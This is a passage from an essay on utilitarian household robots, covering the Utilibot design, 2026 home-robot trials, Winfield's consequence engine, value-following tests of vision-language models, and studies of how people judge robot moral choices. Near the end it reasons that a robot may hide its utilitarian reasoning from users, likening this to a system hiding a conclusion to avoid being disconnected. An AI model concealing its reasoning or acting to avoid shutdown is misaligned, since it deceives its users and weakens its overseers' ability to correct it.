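Even if Ruth and Leo agreed on how to score their welfare, the robot would still have to predict how each possible action would change the scores, and then carry out the best one. Gips treated prediction as an extremely hard programming problem. Cloos proposed a method for it but assumed the robot would have the physical skills it needed.

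### The skills Cloos assumed

Besides sight, movement, conversation and the handling of objects, Cloos assumed that the Utilibot could work out where it was, plan and control its movements, and keep track of where people were. He then added equipment for its particular job:

- a Scooba, the floor-mopping robot made by the company iRobot;
- an oxygen tank and mask;
- a scanner that reads bar codes or radio tags on household products;
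- detectors for hazards in the air, such as carbon monoxide.

All of these skills existed in some form in 2005, but on different machines. The work that Cloos cites includes robots that guided museum visitors, delivered coffee and mail around offices, and helped elderly people in a nursing home. A robot can guide museum visitors without hands, or mop a floor without detecting who is at home, but it would need nearly all of these skills at once to make tea while watching someone for signs of a stroke.

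Cloos also explained that homes are hard for robots because sensors miss things, actions have uncertain results, one choice affects later ones, the surroundings change, many quantities vary continuously, and several people may be present. Limiting version 1.0 to one user in a laboratory full of sensors removed the problems of missed information and multiple people but left the other four.

### What household robots can do in 2026

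Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026 in 30 homes that the robots had never entered. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials. A version trained in the same way, but without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report.

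In Figure's trials, tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. Robots got no credit for finishing part of a task, and a single safety intervention by a person meant failure. But the robots had already learned these three chores elsewhere, so the trials tested them on new homes and objects, not on new kinds of work.

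The robots can also be slow. In Figure's demonstration, folding four towels took more than five minutes and tidying a room took about a minute and a half, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). When the robot failed to grasp the last item, it tried again from another angle.

These robots can do far more than the machines Cloos cited, but a 56% success rate is low for a household servant. If success on one chore doesn't affect the next, a robot with three chores will finish all of them only about 18% of the time. Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, says in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* that no robot can yet reliably do the laundry from start to finish, including sorting, washing, drying, folding and ironing. Fung notes that a running track stays the same during a race, whereas a shirt changes shape as soon as the robot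 picks it up.

Some robots rely on human operators. The company 1X advertises its NEO humanoid for $20,000, or $499 a month. Salvador reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian article published three weeks later, states more bluntly that NEO is on sale but works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset. The robot's hands are less of a limitation. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes their sense of touch and control of force, but says that everyday chores still require reliable autonomy.

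A remote operator could make the moral decisions that Sharkey does not want robots to make. But owners book the operator for a particular chore, so an operator may not be available when someone has a stroke. The operator may also see inside the home, which gives the user another reason to care about privacy.

The robot's own reliability belongs in its calculation of expected utility. In the earlier countertop example, a clean counter was worth 2 points, sprayed fruit cost 50, and each of the two stages of work cost 0.1. Suppose the robot tries to move the fruit first but, with probability *q*, leaves a piece behind without noticing and sprays it. The expected value of the chore is then

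2(1 − *q*) − 50*q* − 0.2 = 1.8 − 52*q*

The chore is worth doing only if *q* is below about 3.5%. If the robot overlooked fruit as often as Figure's robots failed to complete their trials, the expected value would be about −21. A robot that noticed the mistake and stopped would lose only some time, so detecting failures can matter more than avoiding them. Fung likewise suggests judging household robots by whether they can notice a mistake and recover without help.

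Success at tidying is also little evidence that a robot could do the Utilibot's medical work. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which reported benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. She notes that those studies covered various types of care robot and don't establish that the new humanoids can safely provide personal care.

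| What Cloos assumed | In 2005 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around and knowing its location | Robots did this in museums and offices | Humanoids do it in homes they have never entered |
| Handling objects | Research robots, and separate machines for single chores such as mopping | 56% success on three chores; no reliable laundry robot |
| Tracking people | Part of a nursing-home robot's work | Figure's three chores did not test it |
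| Social interaction | Museum tour guides | AI models can hold open-ended conversations |
| Recognizing hazards | Tags on products, and air monitors | Models can interpret pictures of a room without tags |
| A fully observed home | Special research homes | Figure's robots search for objects as they move through ordinary homes |

Robots now acquire these skills differently, too. Cloos's Task Network would store each chore as a series of steps. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* reports Figure's claim that its earlier model, Helix 02, learned to clean a living room using new data, without new algorithms or special programming. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes another learned model for robots working in unfamiliar homes.

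Learning from examples has made robots much more capable, but it doesn't automatically provide the forecasts that the Wellnet requires. A robot can learn to fold a towel without estimating the probability that someone will trip over the basket. The designer of a utilitarian robot would have to add that forecast.

### Recognizing harm before it happens

Brooks doubted that robots could recognize "harm", and Cloos answered that they could use measurements such as a heart trace. Such measurements are better for detecting harm than for preventing it, because a fall changes the user's pulse only after it has happened. To prevent the fall, the robot has to recognize a wet floor, notice that the user is walking towards it, and connect the two. Cloos's tags and databases would help with some dangers, since a tag could identify a bottle of bleach and a database could list bleach as poisonous. But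 if someone had poured the bleach into an old lemonade bottle, the robot would read the lemonade tag and treat the contents as safe to drink.

Brooks's objection was therefore stronger against the Environment Network than against the User Network. It is weaker now, because vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can identify a spill or a crying person without a tag. They don't need a definition of harm to do this, which supports Cloos's view that useful behaviour could come before full understanding. But the bleach in the lemonade bottle would still be a problem, because a camera image doesn't show what a liquid is. The robot would need to have seen someone pour it, or to ask what is in the bottle.

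### A billion states

Once the robot has recognized its situation, it must work out what could happen next. The Wellnet Planner's policy must cover every possible state, and just 30 yes-or-no variables produce about a billion states (2³⁰).

Thirty variables is a small number for a home. Cloos's example question about a stroke uses six, and the body monitor provides five kinds of reading. If each reading had only ten levels, the five together would have 100,000 combinations, about as many as 17 yes-or-no variables.

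A billion states is not hopeless for a modern computer, but each extra variable doubles the number. Suppose a computer can update the values of a billion states per second. One pass through all the states would take the following times:

| Yes-or-no variables | States | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 13 days |
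| 60 | 1.2 quintillion | 37 years |

Policy iteration needs many passes, so the real times would be longer. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

A Bayesian network makes the model smaller but doesn't remove this problem. For each action, a full table of the probabilities of moving between the billion states would need more than a quintillion entries, while a dynamic Bayesian network needs at most 240 if each variable depends on no more than three others. But a compact model of the house doesn't guarantee a compact policy, because the best action may still depend on a complicated combination of facts.

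Utilibot 2.0 would plan with beliefs about the state, and there are far more possible beliefs than states. With just ten states and probabilities rounded to whole percentages, the robot could hold more than 4 trillion different beliefs. With a billion states, nobody could list the beliefs, let alone find the best action for each.

#### What grouping gains and loses

Cloos's multiattribute utility function would greatly reduce the number of scores the designers had to set. Suppose there are ten kinds of bodily damage, each with five levels of severity. Scoring each kind separately and adding the results would take 50 scores, compared with 9,765,625 for scoring every combination.

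Simply adding the scores ignores interactions between conditions. A moderate loss of blood and a moderate breathing problem might each score −200, for a total of −400. If the combination is likely to kill the user, the correct score is close to −1000. The designers could add special scores for dangerous pairs, but they would have to know which pairs to include.

Grouping utilities in this way also leaves the planner with just as many states. To reduce the number, the designers would have to merge states that seem alike, for example by treating the whole kitchen floor as either wet or dry. Planning would be faster, but the robot could no longer tell the user that the strip beside the door was safe to walk on. Merging states does no harm if the same action is best in all of them, but this is hard to check without first solving the planning problem with all the original states.

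#### Looking only a few steps ahead

Another approach is to plan only from the current state, since most of the billion states will never occur. If the robot has ten actions and each has three possible results, it must consider 30 futures to look one step ahead, about 24 million to look five steps ahead, and about 590 trillion to look ten steps ahead.

A designer can therefore limit how far the robot looks ahead, or have it simulate a random sample of futures. Both methods let it respond in time. But a short forecast misses later harm, such as poisoning from fruit the robot sprayed that morning, and a sample can miss a rare disaster, just as a particle filter can miss a stroke. More computing time reduces these errors, but the robot may not have that time in an emergency.

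### Winfield's consequence engine

Alan Winfield's robot, which Sharkey discusses, used this kind of short forecast. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call its simulator a "consequence engine". Their starting example is a robot and a person who are both near a hole. The robot has four possible moves, and the engine scores the danger to each of them from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

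| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide, and neither falls |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls |

If every move leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it collides with the person to keep them out of the hole.

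A utilitarian who counted the robot's danger equally with the person's would make the same choice, since the collision has the lowest total, 8. But if the collision scored 6 for each of them, its total would be 12, and standing still would be better, with a total of 10. Winfield and colleagues' rule would still make the robot collide with the person, because it puts the person's safety first and uses the robot's own safety only to break ties. It therefore gives the robot's safety almost no weight.

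In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought the robot could count as ethical in a limited, consequentialist sense. Winfield adds that consequences are practical for engineers to work with because a simulation can estimate them, and that it is much harder to see how to build a robot based on duties or virtues. This is a fair point about a robot near a hole, but it is less convincing in a home, where a rule such as "never spray food" is easier to program than a forecast of who will eat the food.

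#### One stand-in and two

Winfield and colleagues ran the experiments with small wheeled robots called e-pucks in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres on each side. One robot had the consequence engine, and another stood in for the person. The stand-in could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, so the first robot could save it by getting in its way and making it turn.

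The engine ran every half second on a laptop, because the robot's own computer was too weak for the simulator. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each half second allowed 300 seconds of simulated movement, enough to test about 30 possible moves for 10 seconds each. Winfield and colleagues chose the moves from a grid of points near the hole and the robot's destination. To score this many moves, they used a weighted formula instead of the four-row table. The formula drew the robot towards its destination and, more strongly, towards any stand-in in danger.

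With one stand-in, the robot prevented the fall in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't say how many runs there were. They then added a second stand-in, which started at the same distance from the hole as the first. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), also by Winfield, gives the results of 33 runs:

| Stand-ins saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
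| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot usually had time to save at least one stand-in, but it often set off towards one, then turned towards the other, and reached neither in time. The engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its earlier choice, and the symmetrical set-up gave it no basis for favouring either stand-in. When the robot did save one, it was often because small accidental differences in where and when the robots had started made one stand-in's danger show up first.

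Utilitarianism permits either of two equally good rescues but doesn't recommend abandoning both, so dithering between them isn't a weakness of the theory. Suppose the robot needs 3 seconds to reach either stand-in and both will fall in 4. It can save one by going straight there. If it moves towards one for a second and then takes another second to come back, it has only 2 seconds left, too few to reach either. A planner that compared whole courses of action would give the direct routes a value of 1 and the detour a value of 0. Once it had moved towards one stand-in, it would have a reason to continue, because that one was now closer.

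The robot therefore fails because it repeatedly chooses its next move without properly valuing a completed rescue. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the stand-ins because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine it. That is reasonable for a choice between an adult and a child. But they could have had the robot pick a stand-in at random and keep going toward it, which would have saved more of them without favouring anyone.

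#### Checking every possible run

Physical trials can't cover every situation, so in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the experiment in software on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. A verification program checked every possible sequence of events.

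It proved that the robot always reached its destination, and that a simulated person never fell into the hole if the robot knew of the danger and had a clear path to that person. But it couldn't prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

The robot had put itself in that position because its first move was always to the far corner, the safe square closest to its destination, and it could detect the danger only after the people had started moving. If it had looked further ahead, it could have considered the chance that someone would soon need help and stayed on the near side of the hole. The proof correctly showed that the robot always helped when it had a clear path, but it didn't cover the earlier move that blocked the path. A household robot could make the same mistake by starting a chore upstairs just before its user needed help in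 the kitchen.

#### From the arena to a home

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the first engine tested every move on its grid, while a later version by Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield, for humanoid Nao robots, tested only a sample of the options. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports a series of four experiments in which a humanoid with an "Ethical Layer" of this kind prevented harm to a second humanoid, which stood in for a person. In *could we make a moral machine*, Winfield describes a later video in which an indecisive robot saves both of the others.

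These experiments are good evidence that a robot can simulate its options and act on the results in real time, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in a home. In the e-puck experiments, the researchers told the robot where the hole was, and an external camera system tracked every robot in the arena. The engine also predicted a stand-in's movement by assuming constant speed and direction. Rerunning the simulation every half second corrected small errors in this forecast, but a person may stop, turn round, or step over the hole. Predicting whether Ruth will come into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes requires information about her plans as well as her speed and direction.

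### Whether the robot pursues the value it is given

Cloos assumed that once the designers had set the utilities, the robot would act on them. This holds in the Wellnet because the planner calculates its policy from those utilities. The assumption is less certain for a robot whose planner is a vision-language model, since an instruction about values is only one of many influences on what the model does.

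RobotValues, the set of household scenes mentioned earlier, tests this assumption. Han and colleagues used AI models to generate the scenes and pictures, basing the imagined households on survey data from 64 countries. Each scene has about seven possible actions on average. To label the value each action served, they had a model write the reactions of the people affected and then extract the value from those reactions. In one scene, a robot is clearing a storage area when its owner stops to look through a box of mementos, and the robot has to decide what to do while she is absorbed in them.

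The researchers first let each of the ten vision-language models choose freely, which revealed the preference for safety over privacy, and then told it which value to put first. How well it followed the instruction depended on whether the value matched the choice it had already made:

| Requested value | Correct choices by the ten models | Correct choices by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's default | 65–80% | About 35% |
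| Different from the default | 13–25% | About 20% |

When given a conflicting value, the models did no better overall than choosing at random. A family that told its robot to put privacy first could easily end up with one that still put safety first. The family might not notice for months, because the robot would appear to follow the instruction whenever both values led to the same action.

Misunderstanding which action served which value explains only part of the models' failure. Han and colleagues tested the models' understanding by asking them to name the value behind an action. Even when a model answered correctly, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16–29% of the time.

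Larger models may follow such instructions better, since most of the models tested had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. The test also gave each model a written account of the situation and a list of possible actions. A robot in a real home would have to produce both itself, and could fail at that before it had to choose between values.

Training can correct much of the problem. Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the dataset and tested it on scenes it had not seen. Its accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78%. On a different set of questions about values, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%. Success on familiar kinds of household scenes may therefore not extend to unusual ones, where an owner would most want the robot to follow instructions.

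A designer could also have the vision-language model identify which actions protect privacy, safety or comfort, and have a separate program choose among them according to the owner's priorities. This would prevent the model from recognizing the right action and then choosing a different one, though it could still make mistakes in recognition. The separate program would need a rule for how much safety to give up for privacy, so someone would again have to choose the weights.

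## How people judge robots that make utilitarian choices

A robot can follow its designer's weights exactly and still make choices that the people around it find unacceptable. Psychologists usually study how people judge these choices by describing a dilemma, telling some people that a human faced it and others that a robot did, and comparing their judgments.

### Four miners and one

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported the first such comparison in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, based on two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the story, a repairman or an advanced repair robot in a coal mine sees that a train carrying four miners has no brakes and is heading for a wall. Switching the train to a side track would save the four but kill a miner working there.

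The researchers used three measures: whether switching the train was permissible, whether the agent's actual decision was morally wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, give these figures from the 2015 paper:

| Agent and decision | People who called it wrong | Average blame (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human switches the train | 49% | 60 |
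| Human does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot switches the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

Malle and colleagues concluded that people expect a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for many. The answers about wrongness support this, since far fewer people condemned the robot than the human for switching the train. The answers about permissibility support it only weakly. In the first experiment, about 74% said the robot was permitted to switch the train, and 65% said the human was. With only 127 people, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a third of the time if people judged the robot and the human alike.

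People blamed the robot more than twice as much as the human for doing nothing, but they still blamed it more for switching the train than for inaction. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report a stronger pattern from three further studies, in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action and did the opposite for humans. This may be because people can easily imagine why a human would hesitate to kill someone, and so excuse it, but find a robot's reasons harder to imagine.

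### Using the one to save the four

In the original story, the single miner's death is a side effect of moving the train. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that hitting the miner slows the train, which saves the others. They gave the new version to 199 people, and the difference in how people judged the human and the robot disappeared. Whichever agent they were judging, 36% of people said it was wrong to switch the train and 16% said it was wrong to do nothing. Average blame was about 42 for switching and 22 for doing nothing.

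Eggert worries that people could make a forbidden killing permissible by having a machine do it, but the participants didn't judge the robot's use of the miner more leniently than the human's. However, only about 50 people judged each combination of agent and decision, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The new wording also put more emphasis on saving lives, which may have affected the answers.

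The order of the questions also affected people's answers. Of those who judged the human first, 14% called the human's inaction wrong, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot. Whether it is wrong to let four miners die can't depend on which story someone read first, so these answers can't establish what the agent ought to do. They are better evidence of how people might react to a robot's decision, though that reaction may also depend on what people compare the decision with.

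The answers matter to arguments that appeal to common belief, such as Grau's claim that most people accept a right not to be harmed for others' benefit. Only about a third of the participants thought that killing the miner to stop the train was wrong. Many participants might still condemn a doctor who killed a patient for organs, but Grau can't assume that most people would object whenever someone uses one person to save others.

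### Repeating the experiment in Japan and the United States

An earlier Japanese study by Takanori Komatsu found no difference in how people judged the human and the robot, but its methods differed from those of the American studies. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, then ran two closer comparisons. In the first, 503 Japanese adults read a careful translation of the mine story. About 65% said the robot could switch the train, compared with 55% for the human. They also blamed the robot more for doing nothing, giving it an average blame rating of 30, compared with 22 for the human.

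The second experiment used a harder case in both countries. The agent could stop the train by opening a chute, but a miner would fall through it and die. Excluding participants with unusable answers left 786 Japanese students and 499 Americans.

| Country | Human may open the chute | Robot may open the chute |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 40% | 51% |
| United States | 57% | 55% |

The Japanese students were more willing to let a robot make the sacrifice than a human, while the Americans made almost no distinction between the two. Replications of the 2015 study, unpublished when Komatsu and colleagues wrote, also found that Americans applied the same norms to robots and humans. The claim that people hold robots to a more utilitarian standard is therefore weaker than it appeared in the original paper, at least in the United States.

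There was stronger evidence that people blame a robot more than a human for failing to act. Across the two countries, people gave the robot an average blame rating of 24 for leaving the chute closed and the human 14, but they blamed both about equally for opening it. The effect was not statistically significant among the Americans alone. It was clearer among people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had left it closed. In both countries, this group blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human.

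These averages leave out people who refused to treat the robot as a proper target of moral judgement, for example because they saw it as "just a robot" or held its designers responsible. These people made up 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans who read about a robot. A low blame rating for a robot therefore doesn't show that the public will excuse its manufacturer.

Yuyan Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed an AI more than a human in the ordinary trolley case, whichever choice it made, according to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*. In the footbridge case, which involves pushing a person to their death, it made no difference whether the agent was human. The footbridge result agrees with Scheutz and Malle's result for killing as a means, but the ordinary trolley result conflicts with the finding that people judge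 a robot less harshly than a human for switching the train.

The difference in blame also appears outside mines. In Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz's *AI in the Sky*, three studies of a military dilemma suggested that people apply the same norms to humans and artificial agents but blame them to different degrees. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies in which people wanted human drivers and autonomous vehicles to make similar choices in road accidents.

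People don't always want a robot to save the larger number. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a sea rescue in which two drunk people have caused an accident that also endangers one innocent person. People judged a robot's decision to save the two as bad, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier finding that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions, which *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites from a set of more than 80 experiments by other researchers. Saving two people is a better outcome than saving one, unless people also consider who deserved to survive. The robot in *I, Robot* drew a similar complaint when it chose whom to save by the odds of survival instead of saving the child.

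### Expecting utilitarian advice and trusting it

"Expect" can mean that people think a robot ought to make the sacrifice or that they predict it will. The mine experiments mostly measured what people think a robot ought to do. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied what people predict, along with trust, in four experiments with 2,604 participants.

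In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read advice from human or AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find a group of people in hiding. Another was whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. A utilitarian adviser recommended the killing because it would have better consequences overall, while a non-utilitarian adviser said that the duty not to kill still applied.

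Myers and Everett found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones, even when the advice was the same. People were also less willing to rely on the AI in future, and they put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. Utilitarian advisers lost trust when the killing was the means of saving the others, but gained it when the death was a side effect, probably because most participants favoured the sacrifice in those cases. Once the researchers controlled for whether people agreed with the advice, utilitarian advisers were trusted less in both kinds of case.

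The second experiment, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping everyone impartially. In one, an engineer could spend a week building houses for strangers or keep her lonely, housebound mother company. Only 22% of answers favoured the impartial option in these cases, compared with 45% that favoured killing one person to save others. This could be a problem for anyone selling a utilitarian robot, since people may object more often to its giving the owner's family no special weight than to its willingness to kill one person to save others.

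People again trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma. In dilemmas about impartial help, this effect disappeared after Myers and Everett controlled for agreement with the adviser, so people seem to have distrusted the adviser because they disagreed with it. In dilemmas about killing, some distrust remained, and it was stronger towards human advisers than AI ones.

Participants were also more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when it gave utilitarian advice, while the reverse was true for human advisers. They therefore expected machines to reason in a way they tended to distrust. People trusted unsurprising advice a little more, but this didn't close the gap in trust between AI and human advisers. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human.

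Earlier work that Myers and Everett cite suggests that the adviser's role matters. People rated someone who favoured impartial help as a worse friend but a better political leader. In a study of 23,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, leaders gained trust by proposing to send medicine wherever it would do the most good. People might also trust a robot that allocated a hospital's medicines this way. A household robot is closer to a friend or a nurse, so its owners would probably expect some loyalty.

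#### Following advice from a distrusted source

People who say they distrust a machine may still do what it recommends, so distrust is a poor safeguard against bad advice from a robot. Krügel and colleagues had participants read text from ChatGPT about the footbridge case and told them it came from either ChatGPT or a human adviser. The advice changed people's judgements by about as much under either label. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff likewise found across nine sacrificial dilemmas that AI advice affected decisions about as much as human advice.

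The adviser's manner can also change how people judge it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports an experiment with chatbots that seemed either warm or competent. People tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they credited the competent one with more moral agency, particularly if it gave a utilitarian recommendation. A manufacturer could use such results to make a robot seem more trustworthy without improving its decisions.

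A utilitarian robot would have reason to consider how much users trust it, because advice does no good if they ignore it. Suppose its best advice would be worth 10 points if followed, but the user has only a 40% chance of following it, while milder advice would be worth 7 points and has an 80% chance. The expected values are 4 and 5.6, so the robot should give the milder advice. If users distrust utilitarian reasoning specifically, the same calculation may favour hiding that reasoning from them, as HedonMed would hide a conclusion that might get it disconnected.

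### A robot nurse and a refused medicine

The Utilibot would more often face a patient who refuses a pill than a choice between one life and four. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found that people dislike machines making moral decisions in medicine, driving, law and war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. But studies of patients who refuse medicine suggest that people object to some decisions much more than others.

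In six studies by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, people judged a human or robot nurse who was ordered to medicate an unwilling patient by force. They found it about equally acceptable for either nurse to disobey and respect the patient's refusal, but less acceptable for the robot to use force than for the human. People wanted the robot to respect the patient's wishes, even against its orders, and gave it less freedom than a human to act for the patient's good.

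Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, moved the problem into a patient's home and took out the force. Their 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about Lena, a nurse or nursing robot in the year 2035. A mentally competent patient refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains why it matters for her health, then either respects the decision or says that she will have to take it. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the human and robot versions together:

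| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but rated the nurse who insisted as slightly more competent and trustworthy. A designer who measured only acceptance or only trust could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which robot people would prefer. The results may differ from Myers and Everett's partly because Soares and colleagues measured trustworthiness by asking whether Lena was reliable, sincere and honest, and a nurse can be all of these while overruling a patient.

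Unlike Laakasuo's participants, these people didn't judge the robot more harshly than the human for overriding the patient. The most likely reason is that Lena only spoke, whereas Laakasuo's robot used force. They held the robot less responsible for its decision (3.30) than the human (4.44), which again raises the question of whom a family would blame if the patient came to harm.

The experiment is much closer to the Utilibot than the mine stories are, but it tests paternalism, not the sacrifice of one person for another. A robot that counted only vital signs would probably insist that the patient take the medicine, while a utilitarian robot that gave enough weight to the patient's sense of control might accept the refusal. People's low acceptance of a robot that insists is therefore evidence against the Utilibot's first health scale, but not against every utilitarian robot.

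The study is also weak evidence about whether people would live with such a robot. Only 11.5% of participants had ever needed home care themselves, while 44% had provided it, so most were judging a situation they had never been in as patients. They also read about a single refusal, whereas a resident might hear the robot insist every morning for a year.

The robots in Laakasuo's and Lena's stories did not have the option of accepting the refusal and telling a human nurse, which Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot had. Residents might prefer this to an argument, or might feel the robot was informing on them. A better test would put the robot in people's homes for several months, let it report some missed doses, and record how many residents asked to have it removed.
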